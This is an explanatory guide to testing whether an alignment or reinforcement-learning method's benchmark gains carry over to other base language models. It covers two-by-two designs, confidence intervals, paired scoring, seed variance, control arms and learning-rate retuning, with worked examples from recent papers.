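# Testing whether an alignment method's gains carry over to other base language models

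## Why a better score may come from the base model rather than the method

Developers first pretrain a large language model, then train it further. In pretraining, a neural network learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text, most of it from the web. The result is a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example using the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B supplies George W. Bush's name, then continues with stray facts and scraps of web page. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI built by training that base model further, gives the name and the dates of two terms, then stops.

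Post-training is all the training that comes after pretraining. It includes most alignment methods, the procedures meant to make a model behave as its developers intend, and most training in step-by-step reasoning. The usual evidence for a new method is a higher score on a benchmark, a fixed set of test problems. But that score reflects all of the model's training, and much of that training was pretraining. For DeepSeek R1, the reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, Lambert puts reinforcement learning at 147,000 GPU-hours and pretraining of the base model at 2.8 million. Post-training has taken a growing share of compute since then, but a typical academic experiment still adds a small amount of training to a large model that someone else built.

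The backbone is the checkpoint (the saved set of weights) from which the training under test starts. It can be a pure base model or a model that has already learned to follow instructions. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) starts all its reinforcement-learning runs from a base model, Qwen3-4B-Base, while *DeepSeekMath* (2024) starts reinforcement learning from an instruction-following model, DeepSeekMath-Instruct 7B.

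Base models come in families, such as Alibaba's Qwen2.5, Meta's Llama 3 and the Allen Institute's OLMo 2. Models in a family come from one developer and share much of their pretraining data and design. Some are built from other members of the family. The mathematical models described in *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) began as copies of the general Qwen2.5 base models and then went through more pretraining on mathematics. Members of a family tend to respond alike to the same post-training. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) conjecture in *Spurious Rewards* that this is because their pretraining data is similar.

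### Three kinds of post-training

Supervised fine-tuning is the simplest alignment method. It trains the model to predict good answers to prompts token by token, with the same objective as in pretraining. Developers often use it first, to turn a model that continues text into one that answers prompts.

Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, where a person or another model has marked one as better. The older method first trains a separate reward model to predict those judgments, then uses reinforcement learning to raise the scores it gives. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which dates from 2023, drops the reward model. It keeps a frozen reference copy, normally of the starting checkpoint, and divides each answer's probability under the model being trained by its probability under that copy. DPO then takes the logarithm of each ratio, subtracts the worse answer's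 result from the better answer's, multiplies the difference by a constant, and applies a function that penalizes low values. The loss therefore falls as the better answer becomes more probable relative to the worse one. Because only this relative change matters, both answers can become less probable while the loss falls, and Lambert notes that this often happens.

Reinforcement learning has the model write its own answers and then rewards some of them. The algorithm that recurs most in this literature is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced. For each question the model samples a group of answers. Each answer gets a reward, and GRPO converts the reward into an "advantage":

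advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Training then raises the probability of the tokens in answers with a positive advantage and lowers it for the rest, with limits on how much one update can change these probabilities. For example, in an invented group of eight answers, two are correct, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58.

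*DeepSeekMath* took its rewards from a learned reward model. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks each answer and issues the reward. If the question is the sum of all primes below 20, the program extracts the final answer and compares it with 77. For code, it runs tests. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) makes the same distinction between signals that a machine can check and models of human preference. Lambert and coworkers coined the name RLVR in late 2024, in their work on Tülu 3.

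The base model affects training under both DPO and GRPO. In DPO, it is usually the reference that the loss measures changes against. It matters even more in GRPO, because the model learns from answers it generates itself. If all eight answers to a question are wrong, or all eight are right, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. Many developers therefore test the base model first and keep only problems that it solves, say, 20 to 80 percent of the time, as Lambert documents. Even with the same code and problems, starting from a different checkpoint changes the answers, the rewards and the course of training.

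### Dividing up an 18-point lead

Suppose a team trains model A with a new method, and the model scores 58 on a benchmark. An earlier team trained model B with an old method, and that model scored 40. The new method looks 18 points better, but some or all of the difference may come from the base model.

Suppose model A scores 58 when trained with a new method, and model B scores 40 when trained with an old one. If model A scores 50 with the old method, the new method accounts for only 8 of the 18 points between them. The other 10 come from switching from model B to model A, which would have raised the score from 40 to 50 without the new method.

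The two original scores don't show how much of the difference comes from the base model and how much from the method, so the extra run with the old method on A is necessary. If A had scored 57 in that run, the new method would have added only one point, whereas a score of 38 would have meant a gain of 20 points, which the original comparison would have understated.

In this example, the old method is the baseline, which is what the new method has to beat, and the 8 points are the new method's gain on backbone A. Some papers use the untrained backbone as the baseline instead. That comparison is useful, but it only shows whether the method is better than doing nothing, which is much easier than beating the best existing alternative.

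Comparisons like 58 against 40 are common and often fine. *DeepSeekMath* ranks its models against other then-current open mathematical models, including WizardMath versions built on Mistral 7B and Llama-2 70B, MetaMath on Llama-2 70B, and ToRA on CodeLlama 34B. This ranking is useful for choosing a model, but nearly all of it is uninformative about whether GRPO works, because those models differ from DeepSeek's in backbone, data and method at once. The informative comparison is between DeepSeekMath-Instruct 7B and DeepSeekMath-RL 7B, because the second is the first plus reinforcement learning.

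The base model's share of a score difference varies with the methods and models compared. Lambert thinks the choice among DPO and its variants matters far less than the initial model and the data. If so, a table that compares methods run on different base models can easily hide the differences between the methods.

### Three claims that often travel together

Even a clean 8-point gain can support a modest conclusion or an ambitious one. Papers and their readers often slide between these claims:

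- The method beats its baseline on one backbone.
- The method also beats its baseline on other backbones.
- The gain is new ability, and not something the backbone could already do.

A single base model is enough to show that a method beats a baseline on that model, provided both start from it. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) compares three ways of rewarding a small model that answers questions using a search tool, and it holds the rest of the recipe fixed. All the runs start from Qwen3.5-0.8B, and the paper lists using only this model as one of the limits on its result. The comparison of rewards is sound for Qwen3.5-0.8B, but running more seeds (repeat runs with different random numbers) on it can't show whether the same reward would come last on a small Llama model.

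Training both the method and the baseline from a second base model directly tests whether the gain depends on the first one. Most readers of methods papers care mainly about whether the gain carries over, because they intend to apply the method to another model, quite possibly one that does not exist yet.

The claim about new ability is harder to establish. Suppose a backbone solves a certain kind of problem in one attempt out of ten before training and nine out of ten afterward. The benchmark score rises sharply, but the backbone could already produce the solution, and training has only made it do so more reliably. Lambert calls the general form of this idea the elicitation view of post-training, in which the base model holds most of the potential and post-training draws it out. He expects the view to hold for light post-training and to fit less well where laboratories spend heavily on reinforcement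 learning.

Researchers disagree about whether RLVR only elicits what the base model can already do. Shao and colleagues lean towards the view that it does, at least at the scale of compute available to open projects. Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleRL-Zoo*, argue that reinforcement learning does more than reshuffle answers the base model would have given anyway. Their argument rests on pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If training only made existing solutions more frequent, the untrained model should catch up given enough attempts. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) took up the unresolved dispute in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*.

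Testing on a second base model cannot settle whether a method teaches a skill or merely elicits one the model already has. Two base models trained on a lot of mathematics may well have the same latent skill, and a method that elicits it will then succeed on both. A failure on the second model is slightly more informative, since it suggests that the gain depended on something particular to the first, perhaps a skill that only it had or training settings that happened to suit it. Elicited ability is still worth having, but the next base model may have nothing comparable to elicit.

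### How Qwen became the usual starting point

This would have caused little trouble if researchers had spread their experiments over many model families, but in open work on reinforcement learning they mostly did not. Shao and colleagues describe Qwen as the field's "de facto choice" and cite many papers whose conclusions rest mainly on one model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

Convenience is a large part of why researchers use Qwen2.5. Alibaba released it in September 2024 in seven sizes, from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, each as both a base and an instruction-tuned model. The Qwen Team's *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) lists the permissive Apache 2.0 license for five of the seven. The small sizes matter a lot to university groups, which may have only a few GPUs. The search-agent project, for instance, ran on a single four-GPU machine.

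The models were also good at mathematics before reinforcement learning. Their pretraining covered 18 trillion tokens, including mathematics and code data and synthetic text from earlier Qwen models. For the Qwen2.5-Math versions, Yang and colleagues report a further corpus of more than a trillion tokens, partly made of question-and-answer pairs generated by earlier Qwen models. A base model like this often gets some of its eight answers right, which GRPO needs in order to learn. *OctoThinker*, a project that tries to give other models the same property, describes Qwen as "RL-friendly".

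DeepSeek's work on R1 showed that long chains of reasoning could emerge from reinforcement learning applied directly to a base model, with simple rule-based rewards. Many groups wanted to reproduce this, but the base model had 671 billion parameters and was far too large for most of them to train. Zeng and colleagues recount that the open attempts centered on Qwen2.5 instead, and they doubted that it was representative because its base models already followed instructions and checked their own work before any reinforcement learning.

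Researchers' choice of base model probably also played a part. According to *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, a May 2025 post in the Interconnects newsletter, RLVR shows its largest gains on mathematics with the Qwen 2.5 models. A researcher with a new idea and a small budget will naturally pick a base model on which ideas tend to work, so the published record can skew toward such models even when researchers are careful.

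Interconnects observes that most of the papers questioning whether reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) improves capabilities at all used Qwen 2.5, as did papers reporting gains from it. Whether or not two papers agreed, it was therefore hard to tell if their results were due to the method or to Qwen. The problem became clear when Shao and colleagues found that even random rewards raised Qwen's scores, while rarely helping Llama or OLMo. Outsiders could not look up the reason because Alibaba has not published the training data. Interconnects called the Qwen models "messier to do science on", though it did not mean this as a criticism of the models.

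Researchers and developers have kept building on them. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracks new fine-tunes and other adaptations on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. Qwen's share of these rose from 1 percent in January 2024 to 69 percent in February 2026, while Llama's, from Meta, fell from a peak of 44 percent to 11 percent. The figures include hobby and commercial projects as well as research, so they are only a rough guide to which models appear in papers.

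## How to compare a method and its baseline on two backbones

So far, the example compares the two methods only on backbone A, where the old one scores 50 and the new one 58. To find out whether the gain carries over, the team also needs scores for both methods on backbone B. The old method scored 40 there. Suppose the new one scores 42.

| Backbone | Old method (baseline) | New method | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
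| A | 50 | 58 | +8 |
| B | 40 | 42 | +2 |

Researchers call this a two-by-two design, because it crosses two backbones with two methods. It yields four quantities:

gain on A = new method on A − old method on A = 58 − 50 = 8

gain on B = new method on B − old method on B = 42 − 40 = 2

average gain = (gain on A + gain on B) ÷ 2 = 5

interaction = gain on A − gain on B = 6

Each gain compares two models that started from the same checkpoint, so B's weaker start cancels out. The interaction is the gain on A minus the gain on B, and it is zero if the method helped both equally.

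### Is the 6-point interaction real?

Many readers would conclude from the table that the method works on A and fails on B. The numbers don't support that.

Suppose each score comes from 500 test questions. Another 500 of the same kind would have given slightly different scores, and the standard error is the typical size of that chance variation. For questions marked right or wrong, it is √(p(1 − p) ÷ n), where p is the share correct and n is the number of questions. This is about 2.2 points for each of these scores. The standard error of a difference between two independent scores is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors, or about 3.1 points for each gain. The interaction is the difference between the two gains, so its standard error is about 4.4 points.

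A 95 percent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate. The gain on A could plausibly be anything from 1.8 to 14.2 points, and the gain on B anything from −4.1 to 8.1, so the gain is statistically significant on A but not on B. However, the interval for the interaction runs from −2.7 to 14.7, which includes zero, so the results are also consistent with a method that adds exactly 5 points to every backbone.

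The standard error of the average gain is 2.2 points, half that of the interaction, so an average gain of 5 points is significant. The team can say that the method probably helps on average across these two backbones, but can't yet say whether it helps B less.

Detecting an interaction generally takes twice as many questions as detecting a gain of the same size, and eight times as many if the interaction is half as large as the gain.

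### Scoring the same questions in pairs

These calculations treat the four scores as independent, as if each model had sat a different exam. Normally all four answer the same questions, and models tend to find the same ones hard. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends taking the difference question by question, which removes much of the variation in difficulty. The paired error is:

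paired standard error = √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2 × SE₁ × SE₂ × correlation)

SE₁ and SE₂ are the two models' own standard errors, and the correlation is between their scores on individual questions. A correlation of 0.5 cuts the error of each gain from 3.1 points to 2.2. A correlation of 0.5 seems realistic. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) examined more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that on many benchmarks the paired error of a difference is about the same as one model's own error.

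The team can also use pairing to estimate the interaction by subtracting B's gain from A's on each question, then averaging the results and computing their standard error. Pairing only within each backbone reduces the interaction's standard error to about 3.1 points, so an interaction of 6 points falls just short of significance. The error falls further if the new method tends to fix the same questions on both backbones.

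Much of the remaining noise arises because a model can answer the same question differently each time. Sampling several answers to each question and averaging their scores reduces this noise. Wang's example is HumanEval, a coding test with 164 problems. Two models that score around 50 percent must differ by 11 points to reach significance in an unpaired test and by 8 in a paired one. Combining pairing with averaging lowers the required difference to 2 to 4 points.

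The simple formula is also too optimistic when a benchmark has several questions about one passage, because the answers are not independent. On DROP, a reading test of this kind, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the naive one. A very small test can mislead however carefully it is analyzed. In *What Broke & Why*, a book about reinforcement learning on a small budget, Verma (2026) recalls a 36-sample evaluation whose ranking changed when it grew to 500 samples.

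### Training the models again

Pairing makes the comparison between these four trained models more precise. But the claim is about a method, and a second training run of the same method would have produced a different model. In *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal*, Cochran (2026) warns that the study's own intervals have this limitation. They come from resampling the test problems, so they measure uncertainty about the problems given one training run, but not how much the results would change with another run.

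Scores can vary considerably between runs even without retraining. *Honeyed Words, Hidden Daggers* (Kang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) tested an untrained Qwen3-8B 62 times on the same 216 questions, and the scores ranged from 34.3 to 41.7 percent. Every run used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token and in principle should give identical answers.

Retraining adds further variation to the scores. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that when one fine-tuning recipe was rerun with only the seed changed, the variation due to training was roughly twice as large as the usual error bar. *Fine-tuning Multi-modal LLMs with ART* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train an input image. On the small model Qwen3.5-0.8B, the standard deviation across three seeds was 1.7 to 3.1 points on four tests. On a fifth, ToolMind, the three runs' final scores ranged from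 68.4 to 83.2 percent, although all three started from the same image.

Suppose retraining adds a standard deviation of 2 points to each score in the invented example. With one run per cell of the table, the paired error rises from 2.2 to 3.6 points for each gain and from 3.1 to 5.1 points for the interaction. With four runs per cell, these errors are about 2.6 and 3.7 points. More test questions would not remove the error due to retraining.

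A rough formula gives the number of runs a team needs for an 80 percent chance of detecting a gain, if seeds are the only source of noise:

runs per arm ≈ 16 × (standard deviation between seeds ÷ gain)²

If scores have a standard deviation of 2 points across runs, detecting a 5-point gain takes about three runs per arm (training condition), and detecting a 2-point gain takes 16. Detecting a 2-point interaction, meaning a 2-point difference in gain between the two backbones, takes 32 runs for each of the four combinations of arm and backbone. That is 128 runs in all, more than almost anyone has the compute for.

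Large gains are much easier to detect. In *MLToolBench* (2026), a method called SPICE beat ordinary reinforcement learning by 20.8 points on average over three seeds, and by 5.0 points on tasks outside the training distribution. The worst SPICE run beat the best baseline run on both sets of tasks. All the runs started from the same fine-tuned checkpoint, so the comparison leaves out any variation from that fine-tuning.

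Smaller gains over three seeds need more careful interpretation. *PRIOR* (2026) compares reinforcement learning from two checkpoints with different supervised fine-tuning. The averages were 69.58 and 67.47 percent, and the better checkpoint scored higher in every run. But the standard deviation was 0.19 points for one checkpoint and 1.08 for the other, and three runs give only a crude estimate of either.

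Some researchers judge differences between models by the spread between seeds instead of question-level statistics. Wang objects that the two measure different things. On the Natural Questions benchmark, pairs of models that differed only in training seed produced significant differences more often than chance would predict, while on HellaSwag they did so less often. A significant paired test can therefore correctly detect a difference between two models even when the same recipe produced both. A comparison of methods needs to account for both kinds of error. Neither covers the choice of backbones, which is a separate sampling problem.

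### Points gained and headroom closed

Whether a method helped one backbone more than another also depends on how the team measures help. Eight points up from 50 may be easier or harder than two points up from 97. One common adjustment is the share of the available improvement that the method achieves:

headroom closed = (new score − baseline score) ÷ (perfect score − baseline score)

The method closes 8 ÷ 50, or 16 percent, of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score on backbone A, and 2 ÷ 60, or about 3 percent, on B. When a perfect score is 100 percent, this equals the relative error reduction. On A, for example, errors fall from 50 to 42 percent, a reduction of 16 percent. Papers also report gains as a percentage of the baseline score, which makes B's gain 2 ÷ 40, or 5 percent.

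In this example every measure favors A, but they can disagree. Xu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *GENESISFUNC*, generated synthetic dialogues to train models in function calling, where a model has to choose a software tool and fill in its inputs. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B and tested it on the Berkeley Function-Calling benchmark, known as BFCL:

| BFCL category | Qwen3-8B | After fine-tuning | Points gained | Headroom closed |
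|---|---|---|---|---|
| One call to the only available tool | 78.92 | 86.85 | 7.93 | 38% |
| Several calls at once | 91.50 | 96.15 | 4.65 | 55% |

The fine-tuning helped more with single calls when measured in points, but more with parallel calls when measured in headroom closed. The same reversal can happen between two backbones with different starting scores, so an interaction in points may vanish or change sign under the other measure. I would trust a paper more if the team chose the measure before the experiment and reported all four raw scores.

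A ceiling effect occurs when a baseline is so close to the maximum score that no method could add much. A strong backbone then shows a small gain in points, however good the method is. Headroom closed, which is the gain divided by the baseline's distance from the maximum, compensates for this but becomes unstable when that distance is small. If a baseline gets 490 of 500 questions right, two more correct answers close 20 percent of the headroom.

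Floor effects can also mislead. If a backbone never solves a training problem, GRPO has no correct answers to reward, so a gain of zero may only mean that the training or test problems were too hard for it. The floor is higher on multiple-choice tests, because guessing among four options gives 25 percent. It rises further under pass@k, because every extra attempt is another chance to guess right. Sixteen random guesses at a four-option question include the right answer 99 percent of the time. Kang and colleagues found that a trained model's pass@16 was 31.4 points above its single-answer accuracy, but correcting for guessing reduced this apparent untapped ability to 4.2 points.

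### Better than the untrained backbone, or better than the old method?

The choice of baseline matters more than any of these refinements. In the invented example, both gains are measured against a competing method. Many papers make that comparison on their main backbone, then add an appendix that compares a second backbone only before and after training with the new method. Such an appendix cannot show that the new method beats the old one on the second backbone, because the old method might have done just as well there.

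Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, provide a clear case. Their method, DialogGRPO, trains a model to ask for missing information when a request is vague. An outside model first maps out possible dialogues, and the training then favors questions that scored better than the alternatives at the same point. On Qwen3.5-27B they compared several arms, here with the share of requests on which each model asked a question:

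| Arm, all on Qwen3.5-27B | Asks when the user's goal is vague | Asks when the request is complete |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Prompt that encourages questions | 38.4% | 42.8% |
| UoT, a method that plans questions without training | 58.8% | 56.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the best dialogues | 82.0% | 6.4% |
| DialogGRPO | 88.4% | 5.2% |

The method gains 86.8 points over the untrained model. Supervised fine-tuning, the strongest competitor, gains 80.4, so the method's lead is 6.4 points. That may still be worthwhile, because it is more than a third of the improvement still possible after fine-tuning. But with 250 vague requests in this test, the unpaired standard error is about 3.2 points, so the lead is only about two standard errors, and this doesn't account for variation between training runs.

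Zhang and colleagues then ran DialogGRPO on Gemma3-27B with the same training settings and compared the result with untrained Gemma. Before training, Gemma asked for clarification on under 3 percent of vague requests. Afterward, its rate was close to Qwen's. They conclude that the improvements are "attributable to the DialogGRPO design" and not to a peculiarity of one base model.

The second half of that conclusion has decent support, since the recipe clearly changes both models' behavior, but the first half doesn't follow. If supervised fine-tuning on the same dialogues would also have taken Gemma to 82 percent, most of its improvement would not come from what distinguishes DialogGRPO from fine-tuning. Testing a Gemma model fine-tuned on those dialogues would settle the question.

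The DialogGRPO paper compares its method with CollabLLM, a method for training more collaborative assistants, on another backbone. The public version of CollabLLM uses Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so DialogGRPO was trained from that model too. DialogGRPO asked a question on 76.6 percent of requests with a vague goal, and CollabLLM on 3.2 percent. The backbones match, but CollabLLM's training focused on document editing, code and mathematics, so it was not a strong competitor on this benchmark.

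Whether Qwen and Gemma show similar gains also depends on the test. On MultiWOZ, where a model helps a simulated user complete tasks such as bookings, DialogGRPO added 13.3 points to Qwen's success rate and 2.7 to Gemma's. On AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous questions, it added 24.2 points to Qwen's score for deciding when to ask and 42.5 to Gemma's. The interaction is therefore about 11 points in Qwen's favor on MultiWOZ and 18 in Gemma's favor on AmbigQA. The two models look nearly alike on the main benchmark, but both start near zero there and finish near the top of the scale, which leaves little room for them to differ.

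Xu and colleagues handled the competing method better. Their main table compares their fine-tuned Qwen3-8B with ToolACE-8B, which was trained using an earlier data-generation method, on the BFCL tests with curated tools. Their model scored 93.31 and ToolACE-8B scored 91.04. But ToolACE-8B started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which scored 84.00 before training, while Qwen3-8B scored 88.60. That 4.6-point gap between the backbones is about twice the final difference. ToolACE gained more over its own backbone, 7.0 points against 4.7.

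They therefore also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on their own data to compare the two data-generation methods on the same backbone, and their data still gave better results. This is good evidence that their lead over ToolACE isn't due only to Qwen. The DialogGRPO study lacked this comparison for Gemma.

Using the same backbone for a method and its baseline doesn't remove an advantage that comes from the training data. Xu and colleagues took the tool definitions in their training data from BFCL, although not the test questions. When they later added tools from another benchmark, ACEBench, their score on it rose from 78.64 to 81.87, which they attributed to better alignment with its tools. Some of their lead on BFCL could also come from training on its tools.

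Kang and colleagues report their replications with paired confidence intervals, which make it much easier to judge how much evidence each replication provides. They built a benchmark of mock politeness, courteous remarks with hostile intent, from a Chinese television drama. They first train the model with supervised fine-tuning on expert interpretations, then run a round of GRPO. Their new step, Replenish, adds supervised training on questions that the model gets wrong but seems able to answer, judging by repeated attempts. They developed the recipe on Qwen3-8B and repeated it on GLM-4-9B and Qwen3-14B.

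| Stage | Gain on GLM-4-9B | Gain on Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | +12.0 (4.2 to 19.9) | +33.3 |
| First round of GRPO | +4.6 | +0.9 |
| Replenish | +2.3 (−5.1 to 9.7) | +5.6 (−0.5 to 11.6) |

The ranges in brackets are 95 percent confidence intervals. Supervised fine-tuning clearly helped GLM, and it helped Qwen3-14B by 21 points more. This interaction is more than three standard errors, even ignoring pairing on the Qwen side. For Replenish, the new part, both intervals include zero. Treating the two gains as independent gives an average of about 4 points with a standard error of 2.4, which is only suggestive. Kang and colleagues write that the complete loop transfers to both backbones. Their data support this for the loop's internal behavior, since the extra training mostly fixed the kinds of question it targeted, but do not yet support it for test scores.

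### Control arms

A comparison arm can be a competing method. It can also be the original method with parts removed, which helps to show why the method works.

The easiest baseline to run is the untrained backbone with the best prompt the team can find. If it scores as well as the trained model, training has only drawn out something the model could already do when prompted. In the DialogGRPO study, the prompt alone made Qwen ask questions far more often, so it already had some of the ability. But it asked about as often when the request was complete as when it was incomplete. It mostly lacked judgment about when to ask, which training added.

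Supervised fine-tuning on the same data serves as a control that separates the effect of the learning algorithm from the effect of the data. New methods often come with a new dataset, so a gain over the untrained model can't be attributed to the algorithm alone. Supervised fine-tuning accounted for most of the DialogGRPO gain.

A format-only reward is given for presenting an answer correctly, such as in the box the grading program reads, whether or not the answer is right. Some backbones produce the right answer but put it where the program can't find it. If format-only training raises scores as much as the full method does, most of the method's gain came from presentation.

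Kang and colleagues ran a supervised version of this control on Qwen3-8B. When they kept the output format of their training examples but replaced the expert reasoning with placeholders, the model still reached 56.9 percent, compared with 62.0 for the full examples and roughly 37 before training. When they supplied the expert reasoning as prose that the program could not parse, the score was 1.9 percent, because 95 percent of the outputs failed to parse. When they shuffled the content of the examples, the gain fell from 25.5 points to 2.8. Format therefore mattered a great deal but was not enough by itself. They credit the combination of correct answers and a format that the reward program can read.

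The strictest control, and the one that exposed the problem with Qwen, is a spurious reward. Training runs as usual, but the reward carries no information about which answers are correct; it can be a coin flip for each answer. Any gain that remains must come from something other than learning what is right, such as training amplifying a habit the backbone already had. Without this control, a team that sees scores rise under a correct reward cannot tell how much of the rise depended on the reward being correct.

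Both backbones need these controls. A backbone that already writes its answers in the expected place has little to gain from a format reward, while another may gain 20 points, so the result of a control on A can't be assumed to hold on B. With three seeds on each backbone, the five trained arms (the new method, the old method, supervised fine-tuning, a format-only reward and a spurious reward) require 30 training runs. If a team has compute for only one extra arm on the second backbone, that arm should usually be the old method.

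## What must be matched or retuned when the backbone changes

A second backbone makes a fair comparison harder because the same setting can affect each model differently. A learning rate that suits Qwen may be far too high for Llama, and questions that are hard for one model may be easy for the other.

Within each backbone, the method and the baseline should get the same data, prompts, compute, tuning effort and scoring. But when the backbone changes, the team should often repeat the procedure used to choose a setting, rather than reuse the old value.

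### Copy the learning rate or tune it again?

The learning rate sets how far each update moves a model's weights. If it is too high, the model can memorize its training examples or lose earlier skills, and if it is too low, the model learns little. The best learning rate differs between models, as do the best values of other hyperparameters (settings the team chooses before training), such as the batch size and the number of passes over the data.

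Suppose the team in the invented example tuned its new method on backbone A and then moves to backbone B. If it copies the settings, a small gain on B may only mean that the settings suit A better than B. If it retunes the new method on B but runs the old method once with default settings, the new method gets more attempts than the old one.

Extra tuning runs can raise a method's best score substantially by chance. Suppose scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, and none of the settings the team tries makes any difference. On average, the best of three runs will beat a typical run by 1.7 points, and the best of ten will beat it by 3.1. A team that compares its best of ten runs with a single run of the old method will tend to find a gain of about 3 points even if the new method adds nothing. That is larger than the 2-point gain on backbone B in the invented table.

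### A learning rate that suited Qwen but not Llama

Ma and Anand (2026), in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, show how much a copied setting can distort a replication. They trained models to write short programs in a language of 119 basic operations. The model sees three pairs of input and output number grids and has to write a program that turns each input into its output. A depth-2 task requires combining operations. Ma and Anand found that models learned to combine operations from supervised fine-tuning, provided that the training examples had no shortcut solutions. Reinforcement learning afterward only made the model more reliable at finding solutions it could already reach.

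The recipe was developed on Qwen3-8B, where the learning rate, batch size and number of passes were chosen in a sweep, a series of trial runs with different values. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct overfitted at the Qwen learning rate, so two lower rates were tried. All the runs below used 100 depth-2 training examples. Validation loss measures how badly a model predicts examples outside its training set, so lower is better.

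| Model | Learning rate | Validation loss | Depth-2 pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.00005 (from Qwen) | 0.247 | 2.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.00002 | 0.166 | 9.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.00001 | 0.175 | 8.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00005 | – | 12.1% |

With Qwen's learning rate, Llama would have trailed Qwen by 9.9 points, and the finding would have looked specific to Qwen. With the better rate, it trailed by 2.3 points, just over one standard error on 500 test tasks. Both models start near zero on these tasks, so most of the apparent difference in gains came from the learning rate. The best rate lay between two worse ones, which suggests the sweep covered the right range.

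The tuning was still uneven. Ma and Anand varied three hyperparameters on Qwen but only one on Llama. They ran the Llama sweep on the instruction-tuned version and used the best rate from it for the base version too. The base version's validation loss was similar, at 0.185, and they took this as evidence that both versions have the same best rate. The similar loss shows that this rate works for the base version, but they report no other rate for it, so another might work better. The base version reached 6.6 percent on depth-2 tasks, and better tuning might have raised that.

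The reinforcement-learning runs on Llama used the same learning rate, drift penalty and group size as those on Qwen. Reinforcement learning produced no clear improvement on depth-3 or depth-4 tasks with either model. A sweep of reinforcement-learning settings on Qwen supports the result there, but the settings were not retuned for Llama, so the Llama result is weaker evidence that reinforcement learning can't help.

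### An equal tuning budget for every cell

The fairest solution is to give each cell of the two-by-two design the same tuning budget. The team tries the same number of configurations in each cell, over equally wide ranges, and picks each cell's best on validation data, which is kept out of both training and the final test. It then retrains each chosen configuration with new seeds and scores those runs once on the test questions.

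The ranges can be centered on different values for the two backbones. If the best value in some cell lies at the edge of its range, the team should extend the range and give the other cells the same number of extra runs. If a new method has a hyperparameter that the old one lacks, tuning it should count against the same budget, because anyone who adopts the method will have to tune it too.

Tuning eight configurations in each of the four cells takes 32 runs, and three final seeds per cell add 12. A team without the compute for 44 runs could try only three learning rates per cell, which brings the total to 24. That smaller search would have been enough to detect the problem on Llama.

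The choice has to use validation data because picking the best test score can make luck look like a gain. Ma and Anand first measured the benefit of reinforcement learning on Llama at the checkpoint that scored highest on the evaluation tasks, and found 3.8 points. When they sampled new answers from the same checkpoints, the benefit fell to 2.75 points. On Qwen, a similar correction reduced the benefit from 4.6 points to 2.1.

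In *ADaPT*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) developed their method on Qwen2.5 and then ran it on LLaMA3-8B without retuning, keeping every hyperparameter from the Qwen2.5-7B runs. The method trains a model to choose between a quick answer and a long chain of reasoning. It applies the efficiency reward only to the token where the model makes this choice, so training doesn't penalize a long, correct solution for its length. They also ran the main competitor, supervised fine-tuning followed by ordinary GRPO, on LLaMA3-8B, a comparison that many replications leave out.

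ADaPT gave shorter answers than the competitor on all five tests, with similar accuracy. On GSM8K (grade-school math problems), it scored 50.1 percent with an average of 321 tokens, against the competitor's 50.8 percent with 514. On CSQA (a test of common sense), it scored 58.8 percent with 64 tokens, against 57.4 percent with 231.

This is decent evidence that the method shortens answers on Llama, because it succeeded there with copied settings and no tuning. A failure with copied settings would have been hard to interpret. But the same settings could have hurt one method more than the other, so the small differences in accuracy are weak evidence of how the two would compare after tuning. One more model is also weak support for Li and colleagues' conclusion that the approach is "architecture-agnostic".

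### Chat templates, tokenizers and training stage

A chat template is the layout of a prompt, including the special markers that separate the user's words from the model's. The team should normally run both the method and the baseline with the template that each backbone learned in training. Some Qwen models are so sensitive to the template that the effect of changing it can be mistaken for an effect of training.

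A pure base model usually has no chat template. Ma and Anand gave the base version of Llama the instruction-tuned version's template so that both received the same prompts. This removes the difference in prompt format but may add another difference, since the base version has to learn the format during fine-tuning. Plain text would also be reasonable if every arm on that backbone uses it.

The tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, comes with the backbone, so the team can't hold it fixed. As a result, the same token limit can allow different amounts of text on different backbones. Li and colleagues, for example, capped answers at 8,192 tokens. If a second tokenizer needed 20 percent more tokens for the same text, that cap would allow only as much text as about 6,800 tokens with the first tokenizer. The team should check how often the cap cuts off answers on each backbone and raise it if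 necessary. Average answer lengths in tokens are also safer to compare within a backbone than between two.

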